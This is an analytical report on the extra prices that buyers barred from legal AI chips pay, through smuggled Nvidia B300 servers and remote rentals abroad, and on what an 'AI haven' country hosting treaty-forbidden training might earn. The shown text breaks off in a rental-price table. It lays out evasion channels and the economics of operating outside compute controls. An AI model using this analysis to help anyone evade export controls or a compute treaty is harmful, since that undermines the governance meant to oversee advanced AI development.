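# What buyers shut out of legal AI compute pay for it, and what a host country could earn from them

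## What is a compute premium, and who is shut out today?

A compute premium is the extra price a buyer pays for computing power because the law keeps that buyer out of the ordinary market. "Compute" means the chips that do AI calculations, and time on those chips. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the best of these chips to China and a number of other countries. Companies there have still obtained them by buying smuggled chips or renting machines in third countries, and many have paid more than a buyer in a permitted country would.

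The same thing could happen on a larger scale if governments ever limited AI training by treaty. Developers over the limit would have a reason to look for a country outside the treaty, and that country could charge them. An AI haven is a country that earns money by hosting AI computing that a treaty or other countries' rules would forbid. No treaty limits AI training today, so any figure for what a haven could charge is an inference from markets where buyers already pay to get around a prohibition.

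### Chips, servers and hours

The chips in question are accelerators, which perform enormous numbers of simple multiplications and additions at once. Most people know them as GPUs, or graphics processing units, because they were first designed to draw images. The same architecture now speeds up work in supercomputing centres and in AI (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips relevant here.

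Accelerators usually come in servers, machines that hold several of them along with shared memory and wiring. Most grey-market prices are for the B300 server, which holds eight of Nvidia's B300 accelerators and, according to Nvidia, draws about 14 kilowatts. A developer who needs more accelerators connects many servers into a cluster. For example, in June 2025 Colossus, the cluster of Elon Musk's company xAI, contained 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s, both older Nvidia models, and 30,000 newer chips.

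A training run produces an AI model. The cluster processes a huge body of text or other data for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers as it goes. Using the finished model, called inference, also takes accelerators, but the work splits easily into small jobs in different places. Training a large model is much harder to split up, so a buyer who wants to train one needs a single large block of compute.

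The unit for renting compute is the GPU-hour, the use of one accelerator for one hour. A run that occupies 1,000 accelerators for 30 days uses 720,000 GPU-hours. In late 2025 the median cloud price for a B300 server was $41.24 an hour, or about $5.16 per GPU-hour, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank.

A developer can buy chips or rent them. Buying also means paying for the equipment and energy needed to run them. Using data on 41 clusters that developers used to train leading models, IFP estimates that servers account for 71% of a cluster's lifetime cost, the network connecting them for 19% and energy for 10%. Renting combines these costs into one hourly price and leaves the owner with the risk that the chips go out of date. A premium on hardware is therefore different from a premium on rental. If the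 price of servers doubles for a buyer and nothing else changes, the cluster's lifetime cost rises by 71%.

### Three prices

An excluded buyer is a state or firm that the rules keep out of the compliant market. For any such buyer, there are three prices to distinguish. The first is the compliant price, which permitted buyers pay. The second is the price the excluded buyer actually pays. The third is its willingness to pay, which is the most it would pay before giving up or settling for a substitute.

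In a hypothetical case, an accelerator rents for $4 an hour to any buyer the rules allow, and a company they shut out rents one from an operator abroad for $7. The company would pay up to $10, because above that it would do better with weaker chips at home. The premium is $3, or 75% of the compliant price. The company would have paid another $3, but this doesn't appear in price records because buyers don't advertise their limits. Observed premiums are therefore a lower bound on the premium buyers would be willing to pay.

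Part of the $3 premium covers the operator's extra costs and risks, and the rest is economic rent, which is income above what is needed to cover all costs, including the cost of bearing risk. (The rental price, by contrast, is the price of hiring chips.) Suppose the operator's server cost $500,000 and its eight accelerators run for all 8,760 hours of the year, providing 70,080 GPU-hours. If there is a one-in-five chance each year that the authorities seize the server or that it becomes useless for lack of parts and support, the expected loss is $100,000 a year, or $1.43 per GPU-hour. Lawyers, middlemen and secrecy cost another $0.57, which leaves $1 of the premium as economic rent.

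$3.00 − $1.43 − $0.57 = $1.00

Of the $3 premium, $1 is economic rent. If the chance of loss rises to one in three, the buyer still pays $7 and the premium is still 75%, but the risk now costs $2.38 per GPU-hour and the operator's rent falls to five cents. A high premium can therefore leave a host country almost no rent to tax. Even where rent exists, the host country competes for it with the operator, the middlemen and whoever sold the chips.

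The buyer also faces host risk, the chance that the host seizes, leaks or loses the buyer's model, data or money. This risk lowers the maximum price the buyer will pay, especially for training, where the product of months of spending is a file on the host's machines.

The evidence covers three kinds of premium. The hardware premium is what an excluded buyer pays for a chip or server relative to the compliant price, and the rental premium is the same comparison per GPU-hour. The embargo premium is the extra that a sanctioned country pays for goods of any kind, including oil equipment, medicine and chips.

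### Who the excluded buyers are

Firms and states under export controls are currently the only excluded buyers of large-scale AI compute whose purchases anyone can observe. Most are Chinese. *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), mentions iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company that rented time on Nvidia's A100 accelerators through third parties. The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, describes more recent cases. The e-commerce group Alibaba used Nvidia chips in Malaysia through Megaspeed, a Singaporean firm that US officials are investigating for possible diversion (passing chips on to forbidden buyers). In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that scored nearly as high on benchmarks as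 the latest from Anthropic and OpenAI. A White House official then accused Moonshot of obtaining Nvidia hardware illegally and of using such chips remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. These companies have large budgets and competent engineers, so what they pay is some evidence of what serious AI developers will pay.

No treaty limit on training exists yet, but developers shut out by one would differ from today's excluded buyers in ways that affect the price. Export controls exclude companies based on where they are headquartered. A treaty would presumably restrict training runs by size, and could catch the richest American developers, who now buy whatever they like at the compliant price. They would have more money and fewer lawful substitutes than today's excluded buyers, which would raise what they were willing to pay. But Moonshot breaks no Chinese law by training a large model,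 whereas a developer that exceeded a treaty limit would be breaking the law at home, where police could reach its staff, offices and bank accounts. Many firms would refuse to exceed the limit at any price. Present prices don't show which effect is larger, so prices from the chip trade are only a rough guide to what buyers would pay under a treaty.

Criminals are a third group, useful only for comparison. Export rules hardly affect them, but ordinary hosting companies close their accounts when complaints or court orders arrive. Some therefore pay for bulletproof hosting, which is server hosting sold on the promise that the host will ignore complaints and legal requests. They rent one or a few machines rather than a cluster, so the sums are tiny compared with those in AI. But much the same server is sold with and without the promise, so the difference in price is close to the price of the promise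 itself.

### The chip controls since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office in the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, began restricting advanced AI chips in October 2022. The controls also cover chips made abroad, since nearly every advanced chip depends on American software or machinery. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* finds that BIS initially underestimated how far a developer could get with large numbers of weaker chips, and put too much weight on interconnect speed, the rate at which chips exchange data. Nvidia designed weaker models to fit under the limits. The best known, the H20, later required a licence too.

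Since then, policy has alternated between tightening and loosening. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up worldwide licensing tiers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In November 2025 it refused to let China have even a reduced version of Blackwell, the chip generation that includes the B300. A month later it decided to allow exports of the H200, the best chip of the previous generation, which IFP rates as almost six times as powerful as the H20.

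In January, the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, published the terms for exporting the H200. BIS reviews applications case by case. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume that goes to customers in the United States, an independent laboratory must test each shipment, and the recipient must screen its users so that barred parties cannot log in remotely. By late 2025, Chinese regulators had also banned imports of the H20 and another reduced-performance Nvidia chip, ostensibly to help domestic makers. Chinese firms are therefore only partly shut out. They cannot lawfully buy a B300, but they may buy an H200 with a licence, or a Huawei chip if one is available.

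All these rules covered chips that cross a border, not chips rented remotely. BIS built its powers around the movement of physical goods, and a Chinese engineer who logs in to a server in Malaysia moves only data. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* called remote access "a path of least resistance" for restricted buyers. The House of Representatives voted on 12 January 2026 for a bill to give BIS authority over remote access, which Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes. The administration acted first, by regulation.

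### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The remote-access rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS issued it, but the Treasury Department and the National Security Council unusually wrote it, according to BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The most detailed account is *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

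The rule requires a licence from anyone who exports or re-exports advanced chips, or transfers them within a country, knowing that they will go into a data centre, wherever it is, that supplies "significant" compute to certain customers. Those customers are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country of Group D:5, the American list of arms-embargoed states, which includes China, Russia and Iran. Switching chips imported earlier for another purpose to serving such customers above the threshold also needs a licence. Commercial recommender systems, which pick products or videos for users of shops and social networks, are exempt.

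"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles, and where a chip can work in several formats the highest result counts. For the B300 that is the 4-bit format. Eight of them together reach 108,000 trillion operations per second, so:

- one B300: 108,000 ÷ 8 = 13,500 trillion operations per second
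- its TPP: 13,500 × 4 = 54,000
- the threshold: 12,000,000 ÷ 54,000 ≈ 222 chips

A data centre crosses the threshold with its 28th full B300 server, a small installation with about 390 kilowatts of equipment. With H200s, the threshold is about 758 chips. The H100s in Colossus alone came to nearly 200 times the threshold. At the late-2025 median price, 222 B300s, roughly the threshold, would cost about $820,000 a month. That many chips would be enough for research and modest models but far too few for a leading one. The rule also combines data centres that share resources and workloads as a unified whole.

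Under a second part of the rule, exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, whoever the customer is, because BIS sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in those countries. But companies headquartered in the US are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). A third part makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have advanced chips made elsewhere.

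The greatest threat to would-be AI havens in the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is in its opening summary. The Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and the consequences it lists include import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and a lower standing in the export-control system. A host country could therefore lose ordinary trade with the United States as well as data-centre business.

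Data centres that were already supplying compute above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that keep supplying it without one "face future export restrictions", which may leave them unable to buy more chips. Many existing rental contracts can continue until the February deadline, and the public may send BIS comments on the rule until 19 January.

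Chinese firms that rented chips in Malaysia or Thailand before the 19 November rule were paying for something ordinarily understood at the time to be lawful, so their rental prices include little or no premium for breaking a rule. The Next Web still described renting abroad as perfectly legal in August 2026. The new rule includes claims about whether earlier arrangements were legal, but Morrison Foerster calls those claims contestable. Buyers of smuggled chips also had the option of renting, which would have held down what they were willing to pay for the hardware.

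## How much more do smuggled AI chips cost?

In mid-2025, a smuggled server with eight of Nvidia's best chips cost about 50% more in China than a permitted buyer would have paid. By early December 2026, the price of a B300 server in China had reached about 22 million yuan ($3.2 million), according to the South China Morning Post. That is almost six times the US price Reuters reported in April. But much of the evidence comes from asking prices for a few machines, and the few recorded prices for larger orders are lower.

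### Prices from early 2025 to December 2026

For most of 2025 the hardware premium was modest. Early that year distributors in China charged about $250,000 for a server with eight H200s, slightly more than the global price, and over $600,000 for one with eight Blackwell chips, according to Arpu's *US Export Controls Fail to Stop Flow of Nvidia AI Chips*. Beven's May article for The Economist, *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear*, cites an industry executive who put the markup at 30% to 50%. In July the Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES reported a price of 3 million to 3.5 million yuan for a server with eight B200s, the model before the B300, and called that 50% above the standard price. That implies a standard price of 2 million to 2.3 million yuan, or roughly $290,000 to $340,000.

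The B300 began shipping in September 2025. By the end of that year, a B300 server cost about 4 million yuan in China and about $500,000 in the United States, a premium of 18%, according to a Reuters report carried by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. When Reuters published those figures at the end of April 2026, the price had risen to 7 million yuan in China and $550,000 in the United States. In June, traders told the Financial Times that they were selling the servers for more than 8 million yuan, according to OODA Loop's *Nvidia’s banned AI chips double in price on China’s black market*.

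The fullest record of late-summer prices is *倒卖B300* (2026), an investigation of the Shenzhen resale trade by the Chinese business magazine Caijing. It gives both spot prices, for a machine already in the city, and forward prices, for one due to arrive weeks later. The gap between the two had grown wide by September. In November, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported a black-market price of $2.8 million. Later that month, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reported prices of up to $3.4 million, or five to six times the US price.

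The table converts yuan at 6.8 to the dollar. Conversions published during 2026 range from about 6.7 to 7.3, and using a different one would change the multiples by a few per cent.

| Date | Price in China | In dollars | Multiple of a $400,000 US price | Multiple of a $550,000 US price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 (B200 server) | 3–3.5m yuan | $440,000–515,000 | 1.5 times the standard B200 price | | DIGITIMES |
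| Late 2025 | 4m yuan | $590,000 | 1.5 | 1.1 | The Standard |
| April 2026 | 7m yuan | $1.03m | 2.6 | 1.9 | The Standard |
| June 2026 | over 8m yuan | $1.18m | 2.9 | 2.1 | OODA Loop |
| Early August 2026, forward | 9.06m yuan | $1.35m | 3.4 | 2.5 | Caijing |
| 8 September 2026, forward | 10.3m yuan | $1.51m | 3.8 | 2.8 | Caijing |
| September 2026, spot | over 15m yuan | $2.21m | 5.5 | 4.0 | Caijing |
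| 10 October 2026, spot | 17m yuan or more | $2.50m | 6.3 | 4.5 | Caijing |
| 9 November 2026 | | $2.8m | 7.0 | 5.1 | Downing |
| 26 November 2026 | | up to $3.4m | 8.5 | 6.2 | Ferreira |
| Early December 2026 | 22m yuan | $3.24m | 8.1 | 5.9 | South China Morning Post |

### Which US price to compare with

Published figures for a B300 server in the United States range from $400,000 to $1.2 million, so the premium calculated from the same Chinese price can vary widely. The Financial Times gave about $400,000 as the typical retail price. Reuters's sources gave $550,000, which Caijing also uses. Ferreira's multiple of five to six implies $570,000 to $680,000. Some of the spread may come from configuration, since servers with the same eight chips can have different amounts of memory and networking.

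For the first half of 2026, $550,000 is the most defensible US price, because Reuters dated it and also gave the earlier price. It is less reliable for the end of the year, because a memory shortage was raising costs across AI hardware by June, and in November Nvidia's then interim chief executive said that demand far exceeded supply. Supermicro's store page lists a B300 server as in stock, with delivery two to three weeks after the company vets the buyer, but shows no price. If American buyers now pay $1.2 million, the December price in China is 2.7 times theirs, rather than the 5.9 times implied by $550,000.

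The gap in dollars depends less on which price is used for comparison. An excluded buyer who pays $3.24 million per server pays about $2.7 million more than someone who pays $550,000, and about $2 million more than someone who pays $1.2 million.

Some of the gap is ordinary tax. China charges 13% value-added tax on general imports from Hong Kong, and the price in the September contract that Caijing saw included tax. Without it, the price falls from 10.3 million yuan to 9.1 million, or from 2.8 to 2.4 times the price of a $550,000 server.

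### Why the price rose

The traders who spoke to Reuters blamed the crackdown that followed the Supermicro case. In March 2026 the US Department of Justice announced charges against Supermicro co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun (*Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*). The authorities arrested Liaw and Sun, while Chang remained a fugitive. Prosecutors allege that a single Southeast Asian intermediary bought about $2.5 billion of servers and that at least $510 million worth went to China within five weeks of 2025, according to Hoodline (2026). Fortune (2026) quotes a text message from the indictment promising delivery of 512 B200 chips, enough to fill 64 servers.

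If the allegations are right, that one channel moved about $100 million of servers a week at its peak. The Financial Times had estimated that at least $1 billion of banned chips entered China through all channels in the three months after an earlier tightening of the controls, or about $77 million a week. The two figures are compatible because the second is a minimum, but they suggest that the case removed a substantial part of the supply.

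The timing fits only partly, because prices were already climbing in early 2026, before the arrests. Enforcement had begun to tighten in December 2025, when the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, a case involving at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips (Arnold & Porter, 2025). Within two weeks of the Supermicro charges, American prosecutors indicted three more people over servers supposedly bound for Thailand. Nvidia told CRN that those buyers never received any GPUs (*US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*). Taiwan and Malaysia then opened investigations, and in August Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people.

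Legal supply did not arrive in the meantime. Washington agreed in December 2025 to let China buy Nvidia's H200, but Chinese customs officers were told to stop the chips at the border, according to Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. Months later, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that Nvidia had sold no H200s to Chinese companies. Some of the premium that Chinese buyers pay therefore comes from Beijing's restrictions, not only from the American ban.

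Demand was also rising quickly. Reported usage of models from the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu, and of Alibaba's Qwen models, reached as much as six or seven times its December level in February and March, according to Morgan Stanley figures cited by Reuters. These companies needed chips to serve customers who were already paying, which made expensive hardware easier to justify than it would be for a training run whose product might never sell.

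The sharpest rise is also the hardest to explain. Spot prices in Shenzhen rose from about 8 million yuan in June to 17 million in early October. Some of that looks like speculation. Caijing found former restaurant owners, gold dealers, bitcoin miners and beauty-salon owners trying to broker B300 servers that they didn't own. The autumn's new restrictions came after most of the increase. Downing reported on 9 November that Nvidia was holding partners who rent out its chips abroad to a 51% non-Chinese quota, and the remote-access rule took effect on 19 November. From October to early December, the price rose by roughly another 30%.

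The November rule also pushed chips onto the market outside China. Stan (2026), in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, relays a CNBC report that sellers were offering thousands of B300s meant for data centres with Chinese customers. Rental prices in Asia dipped (see the next section), but server prices in Shenzhen stayed above $3 million. Operators who could no longer serve Chinese customers had chips to spare, while those customers had lost a legal alternative to owning them. Such a rule can widen the premium by lowering the price where chips are legal and raising it where they aren't.

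### Old chips as substitutes

The clearest evidence that buyers were switching to weaker hardware is the price of the A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020. Servers built on it cost about 200,000 yuan in China in late 2025 and as much as 600,000 by June 2026, according to Financial Times reporting cited by Tom's Hardware. (The article's dollar conversions conflict, but at 6.8 yuan to the dollar the rise is from about $29,000 to as much as $88,000.) The RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation card also barred from China, went from 50,000 yuan to as much as 130,000. It appeals to start-ups because it has 96 gigabytes of memory, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*.

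The price of a B300 server only doubled over the same half-year. It cost the same as 20 A100 servers in late 2025 and 13 by June. Buyers who could no longer afford the best machine bid up the price of older ones, as would be expected if the chips are partial substitutes.

Buyers will pay only so much for a B300, because above some price it is cheaper to do the same work with older chips. That limit is higher for training than for serving customers, because a large training run needs many chips working closely together, and a cluster of older servers is slower and uses more power. In June the main domestic alternative, Huawei's Ascend 950PR, was still being tested by large customers. Its output was small and its software was well behind Nvidia's. If Huawei raises production, the price of smuggled chips should fall even if export controls do not change.

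### How reliable are the quotes?

Caijing's account of a broker named Zhou Zijie is a good reason to distrust any single price quote. Zhou moved to Shenzhen in August and had not completed a sale after two months of searching. He waited outside a hotel where a B300 owner was supposedly staying and met 40 or 50 people, all of them brokers. One would-be buyer sent him a forged record of bank transfers. The one real machine he came close to buying was available only to a buyer who also signed for eight more to be delivered later, so the quoted price wasn't the full price of the deal.

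Forward contracts have the opposite problem, which is that the seller may not honour them. On 8 September a buyer could contract for a server at 10.3 million yuan and wait four to eight weeks, or pay over 15 million for one on the spot. Zhou gave the magazine an example of what happens next. A seller agrees to deliver at 7 million yuan, and by the time the server arrives the spot price has passed 13 million. The seller keeps the machine, pays a 30% penalty and sells to somebody else:

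13.0m − 7.0m − (30% × 7.0m) = 3.9m yuan

The seller gains 3.9 million yuan by breaking the contract. According to Zhou, the servers on the spot market came from earlier contracts that had fallen through. If so, spot prices are based on few sales, and forward prices include a discount for the chance that the server never arrives. A typical buyer in September probably paid something between the two, at 10 to 15 million yuan, or roughly three to four times a US price of $550,000.

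Prices that appear in documents are rarer, and they are generally less dramatic:

- In January 2025 a company that prosecutors link to the smuggling network in Operation Gatekeeper ordered 300 eight-chip boards from the manufacturer Lenovo for $55.6 million. The court documents that The Wire China examined list 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s, which makes about $23,200 a chip. This is what the smugglers agreed to pay in the United States, and so a good measure of the compliant price, but the documents give no resale price.
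- Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026 for $1.7 million, according to procurement records collected by C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks. That is about $30,400 a chip, 31% above the Lenovo figure. The comparison is loose, because the records cover various chips inside larger contracts, but it agrees with the 30% to 50% markup that Beven reported for 2025.
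- A trader showed The New York Times evidence of a shipment of more than 2,000 chips from Hong Kong to the mainland, valued at $103 million, as The Decoder's *Banned Nvidia AI chips worth over $100 million shipped to China* reports. That is at most $51,500 a chip, more than double the Lenovo price. If the chips came in complete servers, some of the money paid for the rest of the machines.
- In Florida, prosecutors traced $3.89 million in transfers from China to a group that had shipped 400 A100s, according to the US Department of Justice. The same group had also arranged to send ten H100 supercomputers and 50 H200s, which the authorities stopped, as Fortune (2025) reports. Nobody has published how the money divides between these orders, so the case yields no price per chip.

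None of these documents records a B300 sale in 2026, when quotes were highest, and the closest evidence is a loan secured by similar hardware. Shanghai Shuoyao, a Chinese company, pledged Nvidia equipment to Shanghai Innovation Bank for 96 million yuan, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's reporting. The equipment included a GB300 NVL72, a cabinet with 72 chips of the B300's generation. If the cabinet was the only collateral, the loan comes to 10.7 million yuan for every eight chips, very close to the forward price of a B300 server in September. The cabinet could be worth more than that, because banks usually lend less than collateral is worth, or less if other equipment also backed the loan. The bank had a stronger reason than a broker to check what the hardware would sell for, because it could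 lose its money.

Buyers of smuggled servers also get less for their money, because Nvidia refuses service and support for diverted systems. Supermicro sells its B300 server to permitted buyers only with on-site service. Independent workshops in China repair banned GPUs, and GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) shows several of them salvaging parts from dead boards. If a server without support were worth a fifth less to a permitted buyer, the smuggled price should be compared with $440,000 instead of $550,000, which would raise the December multiple from 5.9 to 7.4. The one-fifth discount is an assumption, since nobody legally sells new B300 servers without support.

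### What Russian buyers paid

Russia is the other large excluded market, but there is much less evidence on prices there. In October 2024 the United States sanctioned several Indian companies for re-exporting restricted chips to Russia, including Shreya Life Sciences, a pharmaceutical firm in Mumbai. According to the trade-data company The Trade Vision, whose numbers Beven cites, Shreya exported $322 million of technology goods to Russia in 2024, many of them Dell servers containing Nvidia chips. The total isn't broken down by product or quantity, so it can't be used to work out what Russian buyers paid per server.

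An Nvidia chip vendor in Shenzhen said that Russians and Iranians were also customers, according to Stan. If Russians pay what Chinese buyers pay, plus transport, the Shenzhen price is a floor for Russia. But one vendor's remark doesn't show how many chips Russians buy, and Russian firms might buy mostly older and cheaper ones. Prices for other embargoed goods are a more reliable guide to what Russia pays, because customs records cover those goods far better.

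### How many chips the premium applies to

A premium on a few hundred servers is weak evidence about what buyers would pay for a whole training cluster, so the volume of smuggling matters as much as the price. Estimates of that volume differ widely, partly because they count different things.

The lowest figures come from records of individual cases. Besides the university purchases, C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted GPUs, together worth $13.4 million, that reached Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. It searched only open records that name the chips, and says its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume. C4ADS also examined who owns Megaspeed, the Singaporean firm whose Malaysian chips Alibaba used. Bloomberg and The New York Times have reported that Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025. Most of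 that hardware may have stayed in Southeast Asia, so counting it as smuggled would be a mistake.

Reporters who saw sales contracts and company filings arrived at larger sums. BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite U.S. curbs* (2025) summarises the Financial Times's estimate of at least $1 billion in three months. That would buy about 2,100 B200 servers, or 17,000 chips, at the July 2025 price in China. A similar conversion for the servers in the Supermicro indictment uses the standard price of about $320,000, since prosecutors were presumably valuing sales to the intermediary. The $510 million of servers that allegedly went to China would be about 1,600 machines, or 13,000 chips. The intermediary's full $2.5 billion would be about 62,000 chips, though the charges don't put all of those in China. Both conversions assume only B200 servers, and a mix with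 cheaper models would mean more chips.

Estimates for the country as a whole are much higher. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, put smuggled American chips at between a tenth and a half of China's capacity for training AI in 2024, as Beven reports. The range is wide because no one can count the chips directly. The consultancy SemiAnalysis has put the volume of smuggled chips at 1.5 gigawatts, measured by the electricity they use. A B300 server draws about 14 kilowatts, so:

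1,500,000 kW ÷ 14 kW ≈ 107,000 servers, or about 860,000 chips

The number would be higher if many of the chips were older models that draw less power, and lower if the 1.5 gigawatts included cooling and other equipment. Even so, it is several times the roughly 230,000 chips that xAI had in Colossus in June 2025.

At the December price of 22 million yuan each, 107,000 servers would cost nearly $350 billion, far more than Chinese firms could plausibly spend on smuggled hardware, so far fewer can have sold at that price. Most of the chips that reached China by 2025 arrived when the premium was between 18% and 50%. The multiples of four to six date from a period when the known channels were closing.

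The September contract is a better guide than the spot quotes to what a cluster would cost. One supplier told Caijing that its channel sold B300 servers in lots of at least 128, which is 1,024 chips. At the contract price of 10.3 million yuan per server, the minimum lot would cost $194 million, compared with $70 million at the US price of $550,000 per server. The buyer would pay $124 million extra for a cluster less than 1/200 the size of Colossus, with no support from Nvidia and a real chance that the servers would never arrive.

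## How much more does it cost to rent the same chips?

In the spring of 2026, renting a restricted chip cost roughly the same in China as in the United States, although a server cost almost twice as much to buy in China. Two years earlier, renting in China had been cheaper. One contract from August 2026 suggests a large rental premium, but the alleged customer disputes it, and its price per hour depends on how long the contract runs. A host country would sell GPU-hours, so rents are better evidence of what it could charge than server prices are.

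Chinese operators usually quote rent per server per month. A month averages 730 hours, so a server with eight chips supplies 5,840 GPU-hours. Conversions use 6.8 yuan to the dollar unless a source gives its own dollar figure.

### Rents inside China

In 2024, the same chips cost less to rent in China than in the United States. Four small Chinese providers charged about $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s, while similar services in the United States cost about $10, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's AI GPUs are cheaper to rent in China*.

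- China: $6 ÷ 8 = $0.75 per GPU-hour
- United States: $10 ÷ 8 = $1.25 per GPU-hour

The excluded buyer paid 40% less. GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China* gives the same prices, but it relies on the same Financial Times report. Large Chinese companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance, which avoided smuggled chips, charged $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour, two to four times as much as the small providers. Discounts brought their prices into line with those of Amazon's cloud service, which charged $1.88 to $4.00.

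The Financial Times took the low rents as a sign of widespread smuggling and a busy resale market. At the time, A100s rented at a 40% discount, but H100s sold in Shenzhen for $23,000 to $30,000, against an official price of $20,000 to $23,000. Comparing the midpoints gives a premium of about 23%.

The discount had disappeared by mid-2026. H100 rents in China rose by about 20% to 30% between October 2025 and April 2026, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges*. Tom's Hardware reports that a later Financial Times survey found that rents in China matched or exceeded American ones.

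Rents for the B300 in China had risen as high as 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract, according to The Standard's copy of *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at $1 million in China* (Pan, Mo and Chen, 2026). This is the best Chinese rental figure for the B300. The Reuters article, which first reported the million-dollar server, also reported that some companies that could no longer afford to buy were looking at rentals.

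190,000 yuan ÷ 6.8 ≈ $27,900 per server per month

$27,900 ÷ 5,840 ≈ $4.78 per GPU-hour

At the rounder rate of 7 yuan to the dollar, which Reuters used for the server's price, the rent comes to $4.65. That was the top of the range in April, so many renters probably paid less.

The American price for that month has to be estimated. Liquid Compute, a start-up building an exchange for computing capacity in New York, publishes a B300 index that stood at $4.55 in late November 2025 and $7.72 at the end of October 2026. The index rose steadily in between, according to Stan (2026), in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*. A straight line between the two figures gives about $6.00 for the end of April.

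B200 prices provide a check on B300 prices. On the marketplace Ornn, the B200 rose from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 in late April, according to Tunguz's *GPU Spot Prices Surge 114% in Six Weeks* (2026). SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives only $3.68 for April, but its index mixes spot and contract prices. The B300 rented for 28% more than the B200 in the August medians published by Akash Network, a computing marketplace, and 14% more in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Adding those margins gives a B300 price of $5.64 to $6.35 an hour from Ornn's figure and $4.20 to $4.72 from SemiAnalysis's.

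The Chinese rent of $4.78 was therefore somewhere between 25% below the American price and 14% above it. The SemiAnalysis figure is the fairer comparison, because a customer who commits for a year usually pays less per hour than one who rents on the spot. Compared with that figure, the Chinese rent was 1% to 14% higher, and tax may explain the difference. SMM (Shanghai Metals Market), which tracks Chinese server rents, includes 13% value-added tax in its standard price for an H100 server. If Reuters's figure also included it, the rent before tax was $4.23 and there was no clear premium. The server itself cost 87% more in China than in the United States.

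Older chips fit the same pattern. An H200 server rented for 140,000 yuan a month in early August, according to SMM's *H200 price rises to 140,000 yuan/month*. If it had the usual eight chips, that is $3.53 per GPU-hour, or 21% below Akash's August median of $4.47. Akash's price is for on-demand use, so part of the difference is an ordinary discount for renting by the month. But these figures don't suggest that Chinese renters were paying a large premium.

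### The Moonshot documents

Financing documents that Bloomberg obtained in November 2026 (Stan 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*) describe a deal signed in August in which Moonshot AI rented 32 Nvidia B300 servers in Qingyang, a city in western China, for 432 million yuan ($64.8 million). Bloomberg estimated that this was about 350% more than the going rate in the United States.

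Moonshot disputes the documents, saying it has no business relationship with the servers' owner and did not take part in or approve the financing. The owner, Lingmeixin, is a Beijing company whose website describes it as a drone distributor. It borrowed 200 million yuan from a bank to buy the servers, and pledged them and the Moonshot contract as security. After Bloomberg asked for comment, the records no longer mentioned Moonshot. A contract pledged for a loan is weaker evidence than a record of payment, because the borrower benefits from a high stated value.

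Stan's account doesn't include the length of the contract, so the hourly price is uncertain. The 32 servers hold 256 chips, so the contract comes to about $253,000 per chip. "350% more" means 4.5 times the American price, so dividing the hourly price for each possible contract length by 4.5 gives the implied American rate.

| Contract length | Moonshot's price per GPU-hour | US price implied by "350% more" |
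|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $28.90 | $6.42 |
| 2 years | $14.45 | $3.21 |
| 3 years | $9.63 | $2.14 |
| 4 years | $7.22 | $1.61 |
| 5 years | $5.78 | $1.28 |

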